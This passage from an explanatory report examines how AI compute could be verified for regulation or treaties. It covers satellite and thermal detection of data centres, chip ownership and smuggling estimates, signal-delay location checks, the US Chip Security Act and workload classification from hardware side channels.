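Manufacturers' data suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors Epoch AI has observed are smaller. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it after seeing the reference data. A further analysis found that an estimate of IT power has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

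Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

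Comparing independent evidence reduces the risk of a large error. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

Counting cooling units takes trained people and sharp images. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses a simpler method for sites whose power capacity is unknown, measuring floor area from images and building outlines and predicting capacity from that. This works for ordinary data centres with standardised designs, but AI sites vary too much in power density. The developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or 1 kilowatt per square metre. A dense 10 MW facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres, or 5 kilowatts per square metre.

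Satellite images rarely show who is using the chips, and cloud companies and AI developers often keep their rental deals secret. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Its best guess is that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses the chips and "possibly" owns them.

### What the public list covers

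Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* puts their total at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of all those that chip makers had delivered. Coverage reached 44%, over 86 sites, in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, which is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate. The database has since grown to 99 sites with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Their average draw is typically 60% to 80% of that capacity.

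The missing half partly reflects which sites Epoch AI chose to cover, so it doesn't measure what satellites fail to find. Epoch AI covers the largest sites first, and mostly those that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that the many data centres below 100 MW, which it has largely left out, could add up to a significant amount of compute. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. A government that could order companies to hand over records should be able to compile a fuller list.

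However, Epoch AI's database makes detection look easier than it would be in a dispute, because most of the operators in it wanted attention or at least did not avoid it. They announced their investments, applied for permits and negotiated with local utilities, and Epoch AI's searches began with those traces. The database is strong evidence that outsiders can measure a large data centre once they know roughly where it is, but much weaker evidence that they could find one whose operator had published nothing.

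### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites in detail, comparing what companies announced with what was on the ground. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, also contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent check on the method.

Khazna, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced the Ajman project on 15 October 2024, saying it had broken ground on a site for 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free satellite image from the day before, with pixels 10 metres wide, supports the claim that work had begun. It shows a line of disturbed earth inside the site's perimeter, which a sharper image a month later showed was the start of a paved road.

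On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows bare ground where the foundations were unfinished, and in August the metal frame was still only nearing completion, with part of the foundation exposed. According to the Federation's study, Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the announcement still came about four months or more before the frame was finished. The company also pushed back the opening date. In October 2024 it promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it gave December 2026 for the first phase, which is closer to the 18 to 30 months that most data centres take.

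The second site is Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, which runs on gas turbines as well as grid power. According to the Federation, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from a flight made specifically to take them in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines.

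The analyst also estimated the site's grid supply from the size of its substations. The local utility had published an image labelling one as a future 150 MW substation. Another, built later, was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it also supplied 150 MW, and the utility confirmed the figure in a statement. Epoch AI used cooling equipment to estimate Colossus's capacity at 200 to 500 MW, a wide range around the published 300 MW.

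A larger dispute followed in January 2026, when Elon Musk announced that the newer Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI counted enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, too little to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia chips at full power even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI expected the site to pass 1 gigawatt by May. In these cases companies overstated their progress, as firms seeking investors and customers tend to do. Under a treaty that limited compute, operators would instead have reason to understate their capacity, and researchers have little public experience of catching companies that do so.

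Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because the number of chips, their type and their power draw are hard to extract from them. According to the Federation's study, the sensors cannot observe indoor equipment, but images are useful for verifying construction and broadly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's later results support using images to estimate power. Heim and Pilz are still right about chips, whose number and type are estimated mostly from sales data rather than images. A partial exception is the construction phase, when an image may show where the rows of racks will stand on the unfinished floor.

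### Heat and electricity

Ordinary satellite photographs are most useful for tracking construction. Once a data centre is built, little changes between images, and an empty hall looks much like a full one. Thermal sensors, which measure the heat that surfaces give off, can help tell them apart.

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a survey of a 50 MW unit in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025. Cooling equipment covered the roof, so the building would have looked finished in a photograph. A thermal camera on a drone showed that the roof was uniformly cold, and SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the operator had not yet switched the unit on.

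Satellites can observe a site in any country, whereas a drone has to fly close to its target. The British company SatVu sells thermal satellite images with pixels 3.5 metres wide, taken day and night. It launched its second satellite in March 2026 and, according to DataCentreNews UK, plans a group of satellites that could make up to 20 passes a day. According to the Federation's study, images this sharp should show useful signs of heat from buildings and cooling equipment, but the study leaves testing this to future work.

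Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate both ordinary and thermal satellites as highly feasible tools that a monitor could have ready in less than a year. A data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips and coolers run continuously. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from others. The cooling capacity at Horinger suggests that analysts can sometimes do so, at least at a large site.

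A utility could search its electricity records for data centres, because their demand is high and flat, while most commercial buildings use far more power by day than by night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that such a search would also pick up many other customers with steady demand, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. Cryptocurrency mines have steady demand too, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A search would also need the utility's help, which a monitor could not expect in a hostile country.

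Public statistics are easier to get but much less detailed. Internet data services in the Chinese city of Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW. The figure shows that the city has become a major centre of computing, but it covers dozens of data centres. A new 10 MW facility would raise it by about 1%, far less than the yearly growth.

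### How small a site can be

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that picks out data centres from satellite data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed every facility below that size. The sample had only four of these smaller facilities, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and a note describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

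The test does not show exactly where the detection limit for satellite images lies, because its sample contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW. The program might have found a 6 MW site or missed it. Many discussions nevertheless treat 10 MW as the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their own figure rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

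False positives are another difficulty. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms in a search of a million buildings, and inspectors would have to rule out each one. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection still mostly conceptual, because it would need many training images and data centres are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

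Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory also took an engineering approach to the limit. They asked which signs of a data centre would still be detectable from outside as it shrank from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100, and how many ordinary buildings would look the same.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 100 MW and has large amounts of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a site difficult to conceal, even for an operator that tries. Most sites in Epoch AI's database are around this size or larger.

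At 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, the most useful sign is a cluster of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant on a small building. Operators install this equipment only above about 5 to 10 MW, because it does not pay for itself in smaller facilities. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings with more than 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres stands out. There are also few candidates to check. An earlier estimate by Pilz and Heim put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though this was probably an undercount.

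The argument is weaker for sites that use a different kind of cooling. The Abilene site, which is far larger than 10 MW, has no towers and uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, according to the Federation's study. A 10 MW site without towers would still need an unusual amount of equipment for its size, but an analyst would have to notice the quantity, not just the type.

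A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, has no cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, which also serve hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. Central chillers serve 3% of American commercial buildings, but these contain 19% of the floor space. There are somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above this size worldwide, and a search of electricity records would also pick up all the hotels and cold stores with similar demand.

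A facility with 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive outside sign. It fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs only packaged air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Its power demand of about 100 kilowatts is typical of a medium-sized business, of which the United States has millions. Sharper images would not help, because they would still show an ordinary air conditioner.

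### What fits under ten megawatts

Comparing a detection limit in megawatts with the law requires converting it to an amount of compute. The table again assumes 30% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | FLOP in 100 days | FLOP in a year | Main outside sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.6 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^26 | Large amounts of cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.6 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 | Cooling towers on a small building |
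| 1,000 | 1 MW | 2.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 2.6 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^23 | None |

A site at the 10 MW limit could exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days. A run that barely crosses that threshold needs little more than 1 MW if it lasts a year, so it could be done in a building that Clymer's program would probably have missed. By the usual estimate, GPT-4's training run would also have fitted under the limit. A run is less likely to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP undetected, since 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 13 months to do so. Developers seldom train for that long, but it is physically possible. Several sites below the limit might also share a run, if they can exchange results quickly enough.

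These figures hold for chips as efficient as the H100, and companies now install more efficient ones. Google's site in Omaha is a useful example because Epoch AI gives each of its buildings the same IT power, 79 MW, and only the chips differ. The last column applies each building's density to a 10 MW site.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW | FLOP from 10 MW in 100 days |
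|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The whole site had 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW after the third building opened. Epoch AI projects 904,000 at 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, or 4.5 times the compute for 1.7 times the power. With the chips projected for the fifth building, a 10 MW site could reach the Californian threshold in less than 80 days. The last two rows are the least certain, because in May 2026 Google had cleared the land for those buildings but had not started work on them, and Epoch AI assumed both the opening dates and the chips.

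Data on the largest sites point to slower growth. Since 2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled about every ten months, and the record for compute about every seven. Compute per megawatt at the largest sites has therefore grown by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. At that rate, the compute possible under a fixed power limit would double about every two years. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for text prediction, a 10 MW site becomes about four times as useful each year.

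Some of the treaty proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten cover clusters far too small to detect from outside. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre those above 10^20, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites could plausibly help to enforce both bans. But the same proposals would require licences from 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s. Enforcing these lower thresholds would have to depend on records of where the chips went and on people who know about the clusters.

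### Deliberate concealment and secret capabilities

All of these limits assume that the operator is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size, and that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They can say little about how likely such a facility is to escape notice, because there is little open research on the question. Chip sales roughly limit the size of any hidden cluster, since a secret data centre still needs chips that somebody made and sold.

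Governments may be able to do better than this. Intelligence agencies can combine sharper images with intercepted communications, informants and financial records, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that some of the agencies' capabilities do not appear in open research. Agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, which Scher and Thiergart suggest using to find buried data centres. Ground sensors that pick up vibration or noise must be close to the target, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country. Outsiders cannot calculate the combined detection limit of these methods. A well-equipped state might therefore find sites smaller than the public figure of 10 MW, or miss larger ones.

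Combining independent methods should help even without secret sources. A building that looks ordinary in photographs may draw an unusual amount of power, and one with unremarkable electricity bills may have too many chillers on its roof. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend satellite and aerial images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest asking suppliers of specialised data centre components for their records, and comparing data centres with their declared designs, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants. This comparison could reveal hidden rooms for undeclared chips, which satellites could not photograph.

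## Counting chips: production, ownership and location records

Data centres too small for satellites to pick out still need a supply of chips. A monitor can therefore trace these from the factories to their owners, as long as few chips go missing from the records.

### Counting at the factories

Few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the logic, the silicon that does the arithmetic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the logic and supplies it with data. TSMC also dominates the packaging process that joins logic and memory into one unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative supplier of comparable scale or yield. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

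Every chip of a given type needs a known amount of logic, memory and packaging, so a monitor with access to the suppliers' books could count chips separately from each of the three. A company that made more chips than it declared would have to hide the extra logic, memory and packaging. Outsiders can attempt a rough version of this check. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components describes estimates of how many advanced logic wafers and packaging wafers the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, and how much they spent on memory.

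Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could, in the worst case, halt chip production, because there are so few plants. They also think nobody can build a secret plant for frontier chips today, since such plants are too large and complex. That could change if cruder chips became sufficient for a dangerous model. Even then, they expect a secret plant to be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

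Without access to factory records, outsiders estimate chip sales. Epoch AI does this using chip makers' revenue, average prices and reports of shipments. For a particular chip and quarter, the upper end of its 90% interval is usually about twice the lower end. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. Together they provided 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments.

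Sales figures include chips that are not yet in use. A vendor books a sale when it delivers to the next company in the chain, often a server builder, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its totals. A monitor who compared production with installed chips on a single day would find a large gap even if nobody had diverted any chips.

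### Who owns the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but these figures are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which fits a total of 20.2 million only if that total is also in H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is smaller, because most new chips count as more than one H100. Inspectors have to count physical chips, and a million missing H100-equivalents might be fewer than half a million current Nvidia chips.

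The table gives figures for the end of 2025. Its total is larger than the 15 million that Epoch AI announced in January 2026 because it comes from a later count.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | more than 14 million | Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 million | Its own reports of chips and power capacity |
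| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity of its two Memphis sites |
| Chinese customers, legal purchases only | 1.12 million | Sales of chips made for China, and all Huawei chips |
| All others | 3.36 million | What remains after subtracting the rest |

Epoch AI based these numbers on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, not on tracking individual chips. Nvidia has said that the five largest owners account for roughly half or more of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI used analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them, putting Microsoft's share at 21% and Meta's at about 13%, and then converted the shares into numbers of chips. The estimate for CoreWeave is much firmer because the company publishes its capacity. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave's estimated fleet should have earned $4.93 billion in rental income in 2025, close to the company's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

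The "others" include dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by national governments, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has no full list of them. Its records also show who owns the chips but not where they are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their compute.

Customs records help show where chips are. Using trade data, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Ownership data will become harder to keep up to date because Broadcom now plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Until 2026, Epoch AI could assign every TPU to Google.

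### From missing chips to an upper limit

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership data to estimate the most computing capacity anyone could be hiding. Subtracting the 15.7 million from the total leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which would be the upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

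Such a cluster would need about a gigawatt of power, and at 30% utilisation it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in four days. A cluster one twenty-fifth the size could do it in 100 days. The limit therefore rules out a secret cluster comparable to the largest known data centres, but it allows many secret runs of the size that current laws are concerned with.

The figure itself is also uncertain. The remainder is the difference between two large estimates, so a 5% error in the world total would change it by a million, as much as the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten did not calculate how much of the remainder investigators could trace. If the unexplained share stays the same while the stock doubles, the limit also doubles.

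The limit could be too low because it assumes that chips with a known owner are not hidden. A large company or a government could keep a secret site full of chips that the records correctly list as its own. Chinese customers appear in the data only as a group, so the records don't show which companies hold their 1.12 million chips. On the other hand, the unexplained chips probably belong mostly to many small cloud companies, so anyone building a hidden cluster near the limit would have to gather chips from a large number of them.

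A registry would replace these estimates with a record of each chip. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one, and six would also track production. The strictest version would track each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre, and authorities would presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden. Once such a system covers all new chips, a monitor has to search only for those made before it began.

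### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling to China is the best-studied case of chips leaving the official records. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures for China and counts them separately.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three online marketplaces for restricted chips offered by sellers in China and found 132 listings. Where sellers gave their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its estimate for all of 2024, which also draws on press reports, was 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

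Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the flow from both ends. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through another company, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, according to press reports, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

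Epoch AI then discounted the allegations, since courts have not yet tested most of them, and scaled the result up for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators detect about 25% of diverted chips, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess is the largest source of uncertainty on the export side. For the estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

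| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, export side | 2024 and 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale side | 2024 and 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
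| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These results agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. The combined range also looks more precise than it should, because averaging the two methods raised its lower end above that of either one without adding any evidence.

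Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap could come from the two countries classifying goods differently, but its size is about what one would expect if Malaysia were one major route among several.

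By the median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. They would account for two thirds of the million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unexplained, and at the top of the estimated range they would exceed that million. Most of these chips passed through many brokers to many buyers, so there may be few in any one place.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

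Inspectors can visit a buyer to check that its chips are there, but such visits are expensive and not always reliable. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee describes smugglers who learned of inspections in advance and deceived the inspectors. A cheaper approach is to use the chip itself to provide evidence of its location.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time a message takes to reach a chip and return limits how far away the chip can be. The chip stores a secret number, its private key. A trusted server at a known location sends it a random number, and the chip uses the key to compute an answer that only it could give. The server checks the answer and measures the time that has passed:

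distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a server in Singapore receives a correct answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km and cannot be in China, because even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km away. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

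A chip's reply time sets only an upper limit on its distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute, so the chip appears farther away than it is. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that someone has moved the chip. A missing reply doesn't prove it either, because the chip may be switched off, broken or on a network with no outside connection.

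The result also cannot be more precise than the distance to the nearest trusted server. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two buildings in the same city.

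The method depends on keeping the private key inside the chip. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect chips will need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method to monitor one another.

The nearest thing to a large trial is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's server collects routine measurements (telemetry) from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service relies partly on communication delays to check whether the chips are at an authorised site, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging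 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine is available only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, lacks it, and Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hopper chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, far fewer than the roughly 520,000 that CoreWeave alone owned at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a starting date or explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location during an audit. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia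 has announced no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The number of chips enrolled is not evidence that the tool would catch a determined smuggler, who would have good reason to keep diverted chips off it.

### American law in late 2026

No American law yet requires location tracking, but Congress is close to passing one. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but as of 5 December it had not yet voted on the final version.

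The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism", a means of checking whether someone has diverted them. The term covers both signal-based location checks and periodic audits of the buyer's site. The department may accept companies' existing security practices and waive some of the rules if they would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The department could therefore implement the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

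Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be periodic, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification. Rehman has no legal training, but the cases in Allen's testimony support the point.

Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account. Eight months after the association's statement, it made its own tracking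 tool compulsory for some customers.

The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would tighten controls on chip-making equipment. The government currently allows sales of the older H200 chip to China case by case, although Nvidia says the company has stopped making it. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 begins to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of large clusters abroad. The Senate has separately passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, but the House has not yet voted on it.

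All of these measures aim to keep chips out of China, which is a narrower task than monitoring AI development. The Chip Security Act covers exports and transfers abroad, so it would not provide a record of the chips that American developers use at home, even though nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

### Chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring both chips and data centres but expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and as developers get better at spreading one training run over many sites, a monitor would have to find more and smaller ones. All of these sites need chips, which come from a handful of companies. Tracking chips is also more direct, because limits on AI development restrict how chips are used.

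Inspectors could do this with existing technology by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors in, and the work grows with the number of owners. Five companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so checking most of it would involve few owners. The remaining cloud companies and their many sites would take far more effort per chip.

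Older chips are the hardest to bring into such a system. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 left the factory before any tracking requirement existed, and AI chips last for several years. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a second, secure processor to existing chips, but this requires finding the chips first. A million hidden H100-equivalents would have been 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and would be less than 1% two years later if the stock kept growing at its recent rate. But they could still do the same amount of computing, and better algorithms would let their owner do more with it.

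Resale creates a similar difficulty, because a registry is accurate only if every later owner reports each sale. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department write rules on reporting changes of end user, but those rules would bind companies within reach of American law and would not stop a broker who has already broken that law.

Owners also have reason to worry about who receives the data. Fleet Intelligence customers send their telemetry to an American company, which helps them prove compliance to American officials. A Chinese data centre would not accept that arrangement, and a European one might not like it. A signal-delay check reveals only a chip's approximate location, and servers run by several countries could perform it.

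Chips made outside the monitoring system do not appear in its records. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, but Epoch AI can assign Huawei's chips only to Chinese customers as a group. The US Commerce Department said in May 2025 guidance that its export rules probably apply to Huawei's Ascend chips, even inside China, but that legal claim does not tell the department how many there are or who bought them. Counting the chips as they leave the factory would require inspectors in Chinese plants, and therefore an agreement with Beijing.

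## Telling training from other work: experiments on chips and networks

A complete register of chips, their owners and their locations would not show what the chips are computing. To find out whether a cluster is training a model, serving users or simulating the weather, a monitor has to infer it from side effects of the work, such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. This is called workload classification. Several groups tested it on real hardware in 2026, and it worked well in most of their tests, the largest of which used eight chips.

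### Why training leaves a different trace

Training and inference both run a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and an optimizer update, which changes the model's parameters. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this as a physical constraint that no operator can remove without giving up training.

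A machine's total energy use is a poor guide to whether it is training a model, because inference on three times as many tokens uses as much energy as training. After measuring Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) concluded in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power meter alone only weakly limits how much computation can be hidden. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic does not reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them had the same balance as training. Prompt processing, in which a language model processes the user's text before it answers, came especially close because the model handles many tokens at once and spends most of its time on arithmetic, as it does in training. When it writes the answer, one token at a time, it mostly waits for memory.

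The pattern over time is more useful. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update stands out most on a single chip. The update moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power briefly dips.

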